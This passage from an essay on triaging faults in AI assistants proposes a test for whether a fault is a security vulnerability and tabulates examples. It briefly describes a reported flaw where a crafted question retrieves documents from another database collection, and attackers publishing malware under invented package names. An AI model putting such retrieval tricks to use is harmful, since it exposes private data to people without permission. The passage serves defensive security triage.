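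The company should ask both questions about its own system, because the same fault can have different consequences in another system. Trail of Bits did this with another flaw in Ask Astro, which it found in the software that sent searches to the database. A specially written question could retrieve documents from a second collection. The flaw mattered only if a public chatbot shared its database with private documents, and Trail of Bits rated it medium severity.

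| Fault | Can someone cause, prolong or profit from it? | Does it break a permission or control? | Who should handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old canteen menu | Not to any useful extent | No | Whoever maintains the menu |
| A coding assistant that uses a renamed function, so the program fails | Not usually | No | The developers |
| An old dose in a hospital's assistant | Not usually | No | Clinical staff, urgently |
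| Deleted forum posts that stay in the index | Yes, by posting false text and then deleting it | Not necessarily | The developers and security |
| An old access list for the salary folder | Yes, an employee can read salaries | Yes | Security and payroll |
| An old payment limit | Yes, with fake invoices | Yes, the second approval | Finance and security |

The old payment limit passes the test even if nobody has altered a document and the software works as designed. It wouldn't get a CVE identifier, but it comes close to the main definition of a vulnerability in NIST's glossary, which includes weaknesses in internal controls that someone could exploit. Under the same test, invented package names in OWASP's misinformation scenarios are a security issue because attackers can publish malware under them, while the inaccurate medical chatbot isn't one unless someone can deliberately exploit its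 errors.

The main weakness of the test is that almost any wrong answer can benefit somebody. An employee could insist on last year's price in the canteen, and a customer could claim a discount that an airline's chatbot wrongly offered. A security team that counted every benefit it could imagine could answer yes every time, which would make the test as broad as OWASP's list. An overworked team could dismiss anything it hadn't yet seen happen, including the invoice fraud.

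One remedy is to require anyone who answers yes to say who would exploit the fault, how they would learn of it and roughly what they would gain. For the payment limit, a dishonest employee could learn of the fault by asking the assistant and gain up to $9,000 per invoice. For the canteen menu, the gain is perhaps a dollar. The company can then ignore gains below an amount it set in advance.

Setting such an amount partly concedes the inclusive side's point, because the company is now weighing harm. It then has to explain why a $9,000 fraud goes to the security team and a dangerous dose doesn't. The best answer is that the company uses the test to decide who investigates, and should use the likely harm to decide how quickly they act. That works only if quality reports have deadlines too. Otherwise, a hospital nurse who finds an outdated dose would do better to report it as a vulnerability,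 because only security reports would have a deadline.
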